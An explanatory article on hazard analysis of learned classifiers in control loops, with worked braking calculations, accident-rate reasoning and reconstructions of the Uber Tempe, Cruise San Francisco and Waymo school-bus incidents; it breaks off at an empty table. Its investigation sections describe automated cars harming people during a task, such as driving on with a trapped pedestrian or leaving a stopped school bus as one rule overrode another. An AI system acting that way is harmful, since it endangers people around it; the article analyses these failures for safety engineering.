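# Hazard analysis of learned classifiers inside deployed control loops

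## Classifiers, control loops and hazards: the basic terms

A learned classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of several categories, using a rule learned from examples rather than written by a person. A control loop is a cycle in which a system senses its surroundings, decides, acts, and senses the result. A thermostat and a heater form a simple one. When engineers put a classifier inside a control loop, its labels can control machinery or medical treatment, so a wrong label can injure someone. Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that identifies in advance which states of a system can lead to harm and how the system might get into them.

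Loops of this kind are used in many fields. In driving, classifiers identify pedestrians, vehicles and traffic signs for software that brakes and steers. In aviation, *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) describes a detector that finds runway and taxiway centre lines in bad weather. In one image, the detector also marked the joints in the concrete. In medicine, most US states have programmes that require doctors and pharmacists to score a patient's risk of drug misuse. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) analyses a scoring system modelled on these programmes. In security, the same paper analyses facial recognition of the kind that law enforcement uses, with the same method.

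### One loop, step by step

In a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians, for example, a forward-facing camera might deliver ten frames a second. A classifier reports whether each frame contains a pedestrian and where. (Strictly, this model is an object detector, which places boxes in the image and classifies what each box contains.) A tracker then joins the detections from successive frames into a single moving object with a position and a speed. It usually requires several detections before it reports an object, because otherwise a false detection in a single frame could set off the brakes.

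A decision rule compares the object's path with the car's and computes the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. If the time falls below a threshold, the rule triggers braking. Brake pressure builds and the car slows. The camera's next frame therefore differs from the one it would have recorded had the car not braked, and the cycle starts again.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a working system of this type, SMIRK, along with its safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its stages come in a slightly different order. A radar first tracks objects. When it reports an object less than four seconds from collision, the camera model checks for a pedestrian at that position. If the model recognises one, the car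 brakes at full power.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for a hazard analysis method, gives these parts general names. A controller sends control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its actions using a process model, which is a stored representation of the current state. In the car, the tracker's list of objects makes up much of the process model. Molloy and McDermid point out that the decision logic has to treat this list as true because it has nothing else to check the list against. Even a correct decision rule can therefore drive the car into a pedestrian who is missing from the list.

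### A worked example: braking for a pedestrian

Some numbers make the time pressure concrete. They are illustrative and describe no particular car. The car travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, and brakes at 7 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration:

13.9² / (2 × 7) = 13.8 m

A pedestrian becomes visible in the car's path 30 m ahead. The car needs 13.8 m to brake to a stop, so it can travel for 16.2 m, or 1.17 s, before it must start braking. Tracking and the delay in the brakes use up 0.65 s of that, which leaves about half a second, or five frames at ten frames a second. If the classifier misses the pedestrian in the first five frames and then recognises her steadily, the car still stops in time, but only just.

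| Frames missed at the start | Distance covered before braking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 m | stops 7.2 m short |
| 5 | 16.0 m | stops 0.2 m short |
| 6 | 17.4 m | hits her at 4.0 m/s (14 km/h) |
| 10 | 22.9 m | hits her at 9.7 m/s (35 km/h) |

The same equation gives the impact speeds. With *d* metres left when braking begins, the car arrives at √(13.9² − 2 × 7 × *d*) m/s. The step between five and six frames looks abrupt because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres, so a car that lacks those metres still has much of that speed at impact.

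The example treats the missed frames as one block at the start. Real misses vary in pattern, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, calculated how much the pattern matters in a comparable model. The car in their model approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s, plans to brake gently at 1 m/s², and can brake at up to 8 m/s². Interruptions of braking that total less than 1.97 s cannot cause a collision, because the car makes up for them by braking harder afterwards. Beyond that, timing matters as much as duration. In one run, two interruptions totalling 4 s led to an impact at 6 m/s, and a single interruption of 2.39 s at the worst moment produces the same impact.

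### Errors belong to components, hazards to systems

A component is a part with its own inputs and outputs that engineers can test separately, such as the classifier, the tracker, the decision rule or the brakes. The system is the set of components that work together towards a common goal. The analyst chooses where to draw its boundary. Leveson and Thomas advise including whatever the designers have some control over, so the system includes the car's speed but not the pedestrian's behaviour.

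A classifier can go wrong in two basic ways. A false negative is a miss: a pedestrian is there and the model reports none. A false positive is the reverse, a report of a pedestrian where there is none, and engineers call the result "ghost braking" if the car acts on it. A confusion matrix counts both, along with the correct answers, by setting the true categories against the labels that the model gave them. With invented counts for 10,000 frames it might look like this:

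| | Labelled "pedestrian" | Labelled "no pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 950 | 50 (false negatives) |
| No pedestrian present | 90 (false positives) | 8,910 |

This model misses 5% of the frames that contain a pedestrian. The confusion matrix doesn't show whether that is dangerous, because it is the same however the misses are distributed across approaches. If the fifty misses fall on fifty different approaches, one at the start of each, the car in the example stops every time. If they fall on five approaches, ten in a row from the start of each, the car hits five people at 35 km/h.

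Safety engineers use two more terms to connect errors to harm. A loss is an outcome the analysis aims to prevent, such as a death or an injury; Leveson and Thomas also include damage to property, a failed mission, or anything else that stakeholders find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss when the surroundings are unfavourable. In their example of a nuclear power plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material. Whether people die also depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest city, neither of which the plant's engineers control. By the same reasoning, "brake failure" is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself, and an analyst who starts from it may never consider the other causes.

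For the braking car, the loss is a pedestrian's injury or death, and the hazard is the car moving towards a pedestrian in its path with too little distance left to stop. If the pedestrian jumps back onto the kerb, nobody gets hurt, but the hazard still existed.

If the classifier misses a man who is standing on the far pavement and stays there, it has made an error by any test-set standard, but no hazard follows because the car's path is clear. Molloy and McDermid discuss a similar case, a real image in which a detector found some of the people at a crossing but missed three others, one partly hidden behind a pedestrian it did find and two behind trees. They judge that the car's behaviour would arguably still have been safe, since the detector had found the person most at risk. Borg and colleagues applied the same idea in SMIRK, whose performance requirements cover only pedestrians on or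 close to the road.

A car can also hit someone its classifier has correctly recognised. A child steps out from behind a parked van 10 m ahead of the example's car. The classifier recognises her in the first frame and every frame after that, but the car still hits her because it needs 13.8 m to stop. The remedy is to drive more slowly past parked vans, which no improvement to the classifier would achieve.

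False positives need the same treatment. Molloy and McDermid show a Tesla display with a lorry where the camera had recorded a bank of cloud, and another case in which a Tesla's software mistook the moon for an amber traffic light. They expect no harm from the phantom lorry, which would vanish as the car drove on. The phantom traffic light could make the car slow down unexpectedly in front of another driver. In SMIRK's hazard assessment, missing a pedestrian is more severe than ghost braking, which is braking for something that isn't there. However, the driver can still brake if the system misses a pedestrian, but has almost no chance to intervene during ghost braking. This comparison depends heavily on an attentive driver and would have to be redone for a car without one.

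Writers use these terms differently. Borg and colleagues list "missed pedestrian" itself as a hazard, while *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) classifies missed objects and ghost objects as "output insufficiencies". Leveson and Thomas's terms are useful in practice because they distinguish the man on the far pavement from the child behind the van.

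### Broken parts and functional insufficiencies

A fault is a departure from what a system's designers specified, such as a cracked lens, a leaking brake line or a programming bug, and fixing it means restoring the system to its specification. A functional insufficiency is a shortcoming of a system that works as designed. For example, a classifier can miss a woman in a dark poncho at dusk even when the camera, processor and code have no faults. Replacing the unit would not help, because a new copy of the model would miss her too. Running three identical copies and taking a majority vote is a sound defence against random processor failures, but it would not help here because all three copies would miss her.

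The car industry has a separate standard for such shortcomings, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazardous behaviour in systems that are free of faults, and its introduction names machine learning as a case where this matters in particular. The standard distinguishes two kinds of shortcoming. An insufficiency of specification means the designers asked for the wrong thing or left something out, for instance by choosing too short a detection range for the car's driving speeds. A performance insufficiency means the technology cannot do what they asked for well enough, as when a detector finds too few of the obstacles in front of the car.

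Omissions from specifications caused system failures long before learned components became common. Leveson and Thomas retell one case, in which the legs of the Mars Polar Lander unfolded during descent and their sensors produced a false touchdown signal. Such noise was normal for those sensors, but the software requirements did not mention it, and the software shut down the descent engines 40 m above the surface.

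An insufficiency can have no effect for years until a triggering condition, such as heavy rain or an unusual posture, turns it into a wrong output. Czarnecki and Kuwajima distinguish circumstances that affect the sensors from those that affect the harm. The colour of an obstacle can affect whether a camera-based model finds it, but not the collision. Road friction strongly affects the collision without changing the camera image, and the presence of the obstacle affects both. A set of test images can therefore vary obstacle colour widely and still contain no information about friction.

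The distinction between faults and functional insufficiencies is partly a convention. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, meaning faults in the design itself, but separates them because they need different remedies. The older standard for faults is based on the assumption that the intended function is safe, and it covers departures from that function. For a pedestrian classifier, that assumption is in doubt.

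### Why learned components strain the older methods

Classical safety analysis divides a system into components, estimates how often each one fails, and combines the estimates. According to Leveson and Thomas, this assumes that components behave the same way alone as they do in the whole system, and that no feedback loops connect them. Any control loop violates the second assumption. A learned component adds further problems, starting with its specification.

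An engineer can require a valve to close within 50 milliseconds of a signal and then check that it does, but nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a learned component's training examples as its specification. That specification is always incomplete because no one can collect every possible input. Safety then depends on the model behaving smoothly between the examples, so that an input between two of them gets an answer between theirs, and some learning algorithms do not behave that way.

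The errors also tend to cluster. Training rewards a low average error, so a model does best on common cases and worse on rare ones. The National Academies cite a model that told bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background; such a model could misclassify one bear after another once the snow had melted. They report a similar problem in medicine, when a system trained on images from a university hospital is used at a hospital with a very different mix of patients, where previously rare cases are routine. In a moving car, errors also cluster in time because two frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. Whatever hid the pedestrian in one frame will probably hide her in the next, and the system in the braking example can tolerate five such frames.

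Finally, the component changes over time. New kinds of vehicle appear on the roads, and the National Academies conclude that developers must keep collecting data on them and retraining their models. Retraining can change a model's outputs on inputs unrelated to the new vehicles, so test results for the old version cannot be assumed to hold for the new one. Molloy and McDermid add that manufacturers can now send updates to cars over the air. After an overnight update, a driver who has learned from experience where the system performs poorly may find that it performs poorly in different situations.

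## What investigations of three road failures found

Investigators have reconstructed several real failures of automated cars in similar detail to the invented braking example. In the three main cases here, the car had detected the person or the school bus before it acted dangerously. Most of what went wrong happened afterwards, in the software that turned labels into predictions and predictions into a decision to brake, steer or drive on.

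### Tempe, March 2018: each new label discarded the track

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added cameras, radars, a lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) and its own driving software. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The most detailed account of the last ten seconds before the crash is the *Vehicle Automation Report* from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

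Uber's software gave every object it detected one of four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. The label helped determine the object's goal, which was the software's estimate of where it was heading. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along that lane. The software predicted the object's possible paths from its goal and its tracking history, which was a list of its previous locations. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the car changed its speed or steering.

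When an object's label changed, however, the software stopped using the object's tracking history and started again from the new label. The software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other". It assumed the object would stay where it was, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. The software also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict their paths from their measured speed, but only while it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

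The radar first detected the woman 5.6 s before impact, when the car was travelling at 71 km/h (44 mph) and was about 110 m away, based on NTSB's speeds.

| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 s | other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | standing still |
| 4.2 s | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 s | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
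| 3.8 to 2.7 s | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 s | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 s | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 s | unknown | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | bicycle | in the car's lane, directly in its path |

Until the last second and a half, the software alternated between two wrong predictions about the pedestrian. After changing her label, it predicted that she would stand still. When the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" lasted long enough for another prediction, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a car or a cyclist would. She was walking across the lanes towards the car's path. Her successive positions showed this, but the software kept discarding them.

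An occasional correct label would not have helped much. The software assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, so it could have predicted her path only from her movement, which required an unbroken run of "pedestrian" labels. According to NTSB, Uber's design did not consider pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although its operator training did. NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* lists jaywalkers among the situations operators practised, along with cyclists, animals and drivers who break the rules.

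At 1.5 s before impact, the software planned to steer the car around the pedestrian to the right. By 1.2 s that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software withheld its planned braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber had added the pause because it worried that false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily.

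After the pause, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually. In Tempe the alarm came 0.2 s before impact, and the operator took hold of the wheel 0.02 s before impact. The car hit the woman at about 63 km/h, and the operator braked 0.7 s after impact.

The second of suppressed braking mattered, but the limits on braking mattered at least as much. At the jerk limit of 5 m/s³, a car takes 1.4 s to reach the deceleration limit of 7 m/s². A car that respects both limits needs about 42 m to stop from 72 km/h, which is 2.1 s of travel at that speed. The software detected the emergency only 1.2 s before impact, too late to stop the car within those limits. Braking immediately, as hard as the limits allowed, would have reduced the impact speed only to around 50 to 55 km/h, by a rough calculation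 from NTSB's figures that ignores any delay in the brakes. The best opportunity to save her came earlier, between 5.6 s and 2.1 s before impact, when the software had detected her but kept predicting that she would stay out of the way.

Volvo had fitted the car with its own automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo told NTSB that this was because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. Uber relied on the operator as the main protection in an emergency, but she had been looking at her phone. NTSB's final report gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Uber's test unit had a technical safety team but no formal safety plan and no manager for operational safety. Its earlier record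 gave little warning, since other vehicles had struck Uber's cars in 33 of the 37 previous crashes and incidents.

Uber changed much of this before it returned to public roads in December 2018. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed. It no longer suppressed braking, and it could brake hard to reduce the severity of a collision it could not prevent. Uber raised the limit on how quickly deceleration could change to 20 m/s³, which by the same rough calculation would have reduced the impact speed in Tempe to about 35 km/h. It also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased as a result, but its cars were by then driving at no more than 40 km/h, so this is weak evidence about faster roads like the one in Tempe.

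Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that this version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 m away, 4.5 s before the original impact, predicted that she would cross the car's path, and began braking more than 4 s before the impact. Because the new version contained other changes and labelled her correctly from early on, the simulation doesn't show whether keeping the tracking history would have been enough if the labels had continued to change.

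Uber could have found the unstable labels by testing the classifier alone, but it would have needed night-time recordings of people pushing bicycles. It would also have had to score whole sequences, because separate frames don't show how often a label changes. Even then, a tester might have counted "bicycle" as nearly right for a woman who was pushing one. Testing the classifier alone could not have shown how a change of label affected the prediction, or that the car would wait a second before responding to an emergency, because those rules were outside the classifier.

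### San Francisco, October 2023: a frontal collision recorded as a side impact

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a woman, stopped, then drove about 6 m with her trapped underneath. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause, and a law firm examined what the company had told regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from the two reports and disputed some of their conclusions.

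The software detected the woman 38 s before the impact, labelled her correctly as a pedestrian, and tracked her as she entered a crosswalk against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one, where a Nissan with a human driver hit her at 35 km/h. Exponent found that the software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman were consistent with a collision between them. But the software checked these paths only for conflicts with the Cruise car's own path, not with each other.

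The Nissan carried the pedestrian on its bonnet and roof and then threw her into the Cruise car's lane. Within a second of the Nissan hitting her, the Cruise car's software was labelling and tracking her only intermittently, and it last labelled her correctly 0.3 s before the Cruise car reached her. The car began to brake 0.25 s before impact because it had detected an unidentified object ahead, and it hit her at 30 km/h.

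Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the first collision, and that a human driver probably could not have avoided her either. The first conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures. By its calculation, braking 0.78 s before impact would have prevented contact, and the Nissan had hit her 2.1 s before that. Koopman argues that the car had enough time because it could have slowed down in response to the collision a few feet away. If it had waited until she landed in its lane, it would have had to brake in that same instant. He also notes that the car had accelerated from about 9 to 22 km/h while she was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. He considers this inconsistent with California law, which requires drivers to slow down or take other necessary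 precautions when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

After the impact, the software had to determine which side of the car had been involved. The car would make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but after a side collision, which counted as less severe, it would pull over in the outermost lane, away from traffic. The software located the impact using the tracked positions of objects just before contact. The woman was lying face down, and the car's body blocked the lidar's view of all but one leg, which she had bent upwards and out towards the next lane. Her tracked position therefore did not match her real one, and the software recorded a side impact.

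The car stopped 1.78 s after the impact and moved off again about 0.05 s later. It was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed where it was, but its map mislabeled the edge of that lane. It dragged the woman at up to 12 km/h. A camera on the car's left side captured her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car eventually stopped because one rear wheel was no longer turning in step with the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Koopman points out that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 m.

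Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. The dragging resulted largely from functional insufficiencies, and Koopman cites the case as a reason to look for them as well as ordinary defects. The map error is harder to classify. Exponent calls it a contributing factor, while Koopman argues that map errors are inevitable and that a car should be able to cope with them.

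Cruise's software contributed to the dragging by classifying the collision as a "side impact", based on an inaccurate track. Better recognition of pedestrians would not have prevented the dragging. After a collision, the software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as if it were a person, so it did not need the label "pedestrian" to choose the right response. Exponent therefore ruled out the intermittent labels as a cause.

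A test of the pedestrian classifier on ordinary street images would probably have given a good result, because the model had labelled the woman correctly until the Nissan hit her. Testing it on images of people in mid-fall or lying on the road might have revealed that its labels became unreliable, which matters for the first impact. Cruise would have had to test collision detection with a person lying low against the front bumper to find the false side impact. Only a test that continued after the collision would have shown the car driving off.

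Koopman also asks why the car moved without human approval. Remote staff in Arizona connected to it within 5 s of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. He argues that a car that has just hit something should wait for such staff, and suggests that Cruise may have wanted its cars to pull over quickly because it had been criticized when they blocked traffic. He notes that Cruise staff used words such as "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" about tracking a pedestrian through a collision like this one. He advises that developers' views on which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

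### Waymo and school buses, 2025 to 2026: a correct stop that ended too soon

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo robotaxis repeatedly passed such buses in Austin, Texas, and Atlanta, Georgia. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

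Waymo filed a recall on 10 December. The remedy was a software update, which Waymo had already installed because it owns all the cars. According to its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its stop arm. Waymo had designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While a car was yielding to a school bus, the software could determine that the car might be impeding that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car then drove on to get out of the way, according to the explanation quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025).

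The car therefore had one rule to wait for the bus and another to avoid obstructing it, and the second could override the first while children were still getting on or off. Uber's action suppression, which limited false alarms, and Cruise's pullover, which moved a stationary car out of traffic, had a similar weakness. Both reduced the disruption from unnecessary stops, but they also applied when the car needed to stop or stay where it was.

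A test of the classifier alone would probably not have revealed the behaviour in the recall filing. The cars had stopped or begun to stop, so their software had apparently recognised the bus, and Waymo's explanation does not involve misread lights. To find the problem, a tester would have had to let the car wait beside a loading bus long enough to see the car leave.

Waymo gave a different explanation for the Atlanta incident that led to the investigation. The car first stopped beside the bus, then drove around the front of it and past the stop arm while students were getting off. In a statement in ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo said that the car had approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign were not visible. If so, even a perfect classifier could not have detected the signals. A test set with buses seen from many angles could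 have shown how often the signals are hidden, but the remedy would be a rule for what the car does beside a stopped school bus when it cannot see them.

Waymo said it had completed the update by 17 November, but the violations continued. In Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* (2025), the Austin school district's police chief described an incident on 1 December in which a Waymo passed a bus while students were boarding. The bus had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported that this brought the number of citations in Austin that school year to 20. The district asked Waymo to suspend service at times when children get on and off buses, and Waymo refused. The company told Fox Business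 that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

In Austin on 12 January 2026, the car's software sent a remote agent a query about whether a school bus had active signals, and the agent wrongly answered "No". The NTSB is investigating this incident and similar ones in the same school district, including one two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route. It has not yet determined a probable cause.

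The agent's answer entered the control loop just as a classifier's label would have. Testing the classifier could show how often the software is uncertain enough to ask for help, but not how often people answer wrongly. The incident also complicates Koopman's advice that a car should wait for remote staff after a collision. Waiting would have given Cruise's staff a chance to prevent the dragging, but a car that waits for a remote agent depends on that agent's judgement. Hospitals and security teams depend in the same way on the people who review their alerts.

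In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether an earlier recall solved the problem but is not a finding that the fix failed. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that NHTSA also wants to identify the causes of these later incidents.

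The incidents show that the behaviour continued after the update, but not whether it became rarer. That depends on how often the cars met stopped school buses in each period, and the period after the update is much longer. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. This is consistent with a later fix that worked, but the period since March includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a citation requires someone to notice and report the violation.

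Two other recalls in 2026 concerned different road conditions. In June, Waymo recalled vehicles because a software defect let them enter road sections closed for construction, according to Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), an Albanian news report. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled vehicles over how they behaved around smoke.

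NHTSA is also investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. Albeu reports that the child came out from behind a parked car, that the Waymo slowed considerably before hitting the child, and that the injuries were minor. The circumstances resemble the earlier example of the child behind the van.

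## Why a test score does not give an accident rate

An investigation can explain one crash, but it can't show how often similar crashes will happen. Manufacturers and regulators need that rate to decide whether a car should be allowed on the road. They usually have a test score instead, which is the share of a fixed set of images that the classifier labels correctly. The accident rate also depends on several other quantities, which can change it a thousandfold while the score stays the same.

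### The accident rate as a product

For one kind of accident, the rate is a product:

accident rate = (how often the dangerous situation arises) × (chance that the error lasts long enough to matter) × (chance of harm given that)

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the path of the braking car from the first section, 30 m ahead, once in every 1,000 hours of driving. The classifier fails to find the pedestrian in time on one such occasion in 100,000, and half of those failures cause an injury. The injury rate is then 0.001 × 0.00001 × 0.5 per hour, or one injury in 200 million hours.

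Accuracy measures none of the three factors. Whoever assembles the test set decides how many pedestrians it contains, so that count does not show how many step out per hour on a real road, which also depends on how and where the car drives. Neither accuracy nor the confusion matrix shows whether misclassified frames are consecutive. The harm depends on speed, road surface and the pedestrian's reactions, none of which affects the score.

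Most errors in ordinary traffic matter little. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) calculated how hard a car would have to brake or swerve because of each error that several perception systems made on two public datasets. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their chosen thresholds for a critical error. In one recording, the system failed to match a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 s, yet avoiding it would never have required braking harder than 2.4 m/s², about a third of the car's braking capacity. The percentages depend on the thresholds, and Kaul and colleagues warn that their measures do not replace tests in which the car reacts to its own errors.

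Two errors of the same size can also differ in harm. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) study a motor that uses a camera to keep a pendulum upright. When the pendulum leans by 0.2 radians, an estimate of 0.4 still makes the motor push it back the right way, but an equally wrong estimate of zero makes the motor do nothing. When they trained a perception system with a penalty for the riskier errors, the pendulum stayed up for an average of 492 time steps out of a possible 500, compared with 234 after ordinary training. In a simulated system that warns aircraft of each other, the same approach cut the risk of collision by up to 37%.

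In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) calculate the collision rate on motorways as the rate of severe misses times the share of time in which a miss would cause a collision. (MTBF stands for mean time between failures.) From 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways, they estimated that a car spends about 20% of its time in a position where missing the vehicle ahead would cause a collision. To keep collisions to one in ten million hours, the car's perception system could make no more than one severe miss in two million hours.

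Oboril and colleagues also ran the calculation in the other direction with an academic lidar detector that finds about 90% of objects. In 1.4 hours of recordings, the detector made three severe misses, lasting 17 frames in total, and the model predicted a collision every 0.4 hours. That figure is pessimistic because they assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still. It also counts the 17 frames as 17 separate misses; counting three would raise the interval to about 2.3 hours. They acknowledge that their model gives one miss of 500 frames the same score as a hundred misses of five frames.

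Multiplying the miss rate by the rate of dangerous situations also assumes that misses occur independently of those situations. Heavy rain can both hide the vehicle ahead from a sensor and make its driver brake suddenly. If misses and dangerous situations coincide more often than they would by chance, the product is too low.

An annex to ISO's standard for functional insufficiencies contains a longer product of this kind. It multiplies the rate of a hazardous behaviour by the chance that the surroundings make it dangerous, the chance that nobody regains control, and the chance that the resulting injury is severe. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) identifies three mistakes in it. The annex conditions each chance only on the previous step, when it should condition on all earlier steps. It does not add up the products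 for different behaviours that can lead to the same injury. It also takes the chances from field data, as if they were the same for every car. In the paper's example of ice falling from a lorry, a car that tends to take motorways, or that may drive itself only in traffic jams, will be behind a lorry more often than other cars. Analysts therefore cannot simply take the figures for an automated car from recordings of human drivers.

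Even the score depends on the tester's choices. If a system tracks a pedestrian in every frame but one, a tester may or may not count the gap as a miss, as *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) points out. Testers also often treat the system's output as if it were available when the camera took the image, which leaves out the computing time. In the braking example, a tenth of a second of computing uses up one of the five frames the car can spare.

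### Errors that come in runs

Suppose the classifier in the braking example misses 10% of the frames that contain a pedestrian. If it misses the pedestrian for five frames, the car has only 20 cm to spare, so an encounter counts as a failure if the classifier misses all five.

If the misses are independent of each other, like throws of a die, the chance of five in a row is 0.1⁵, or one encounter in 100,000. Now suppose that the classifier always misses 1% of pedestrians, perhaps people in dark ponchos, and misses the rest in 9.1% of frames. The overall miss rate is still 10%:

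0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.091 = 0.10

But the car now misses every pedestrian in the 1%, so it fails in about 1 encounter in 100. With the other assumptions unchanged, the injury rate rises from one in 200 million hours to one in 200,000 hours.

A tester who counts frames could easily overlook the 1% of pedestrians whom the classifier misses in every frame. A test set may have 10,000 frames but show only 100 different pedestrians, and the chance that none of them belongs to that 1% is 37%. To be 95% confident that the classifier misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians in this way, the tester needs about 300 different people, however many frames show each one, and the classifier must detect each of them in at least one frame.

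Real detectors make errors in consecutive frames. One system that Kaul and colleagues examined reported a vehicle 20 to 25 m ahead for 19 s when nothing was there. Yet Motro and Ghosh (2019) point out in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* that standard trackers treat each frame's error as independent of the previous one.

Motro and Ghosh calculate the effect of assuming independent errors in two scenes from a public driving dataset. In one, a detector loses a car ahead for three frames. A tracker that had given the car a 99.9% probability of existing would lower it to 11% if it assumed independent misses at a rate of 5%, but only to 87.5% if it allowed for misses that persist. In the other, a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles by the road together resemble a vehicle. Each detection has a confidence of only 15%, but a tracker that treats four of them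 as independent evidence gives the vehicle a 99.8% probability of being real.

Modifying a tracker to account for persistent detection errors raised its score on a common measure of tracking accuracy from 81.4 to 86.6 with a strong detector. Nearly all of the gain came from handling persistent false detections. Handling persistent misses added only 0.2 points, possibly because the tracker already allowed for objects hidden behind others.

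The length of the gaps in detection can matter more than their number. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, connected Apollo, an open-source driving system, to a simulator and replaced its perception with a program that hid objects for random periods. The simulated car followed another vehicle up to a red light. Increasing the share of time in which the car could detect the other vehicle reduced collisions until that share reached about 75%, but made no difference beyond that. The duration of the gaps had a much larger effect, and with short enough gaps the car could avoid a collision even when it rarely detected the vehicle.

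The result was the opposite for a pedestrian crossing the road. The system detected the pedestrian in every frame but sometimes lost the track and treated the detection as a new object. As the chance of this approached one half per frame, the car could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake. Piazzoni and colleagues compare this to Tempe, where the software discarded the track each time it changed the object's label. Frequent short interruptions are harmless when the car is following a vehicle that stays in the lane ahead, because it only has to detect that vehicle, but dangerous when someone is walking into the lane, because it has to predict their path. A tester therefore needs to know the decision rule to work out which patterns of error matter.

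### What confirmation rules cost

A confirmation rule is the tracker's requirement of several detections before the car may brake. Like Uber's action suppression, it limits false alarms.

In the braking example, the failure rate rises from 0.001% to 12.5% of encounters if the car brakes only after three detections in a row within the five frames, instead of after one. The classifier is the same and still misses independently in 10% of frames. Every run of three within five frames includes the middle frame, so a miss there, which happens 10% of the time, prevents braking. Other combinations of misses add the remaining 2.5%.

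| Detections the car needs within five frames | Failures if misses are independent | Failures if it always misses 1% of pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
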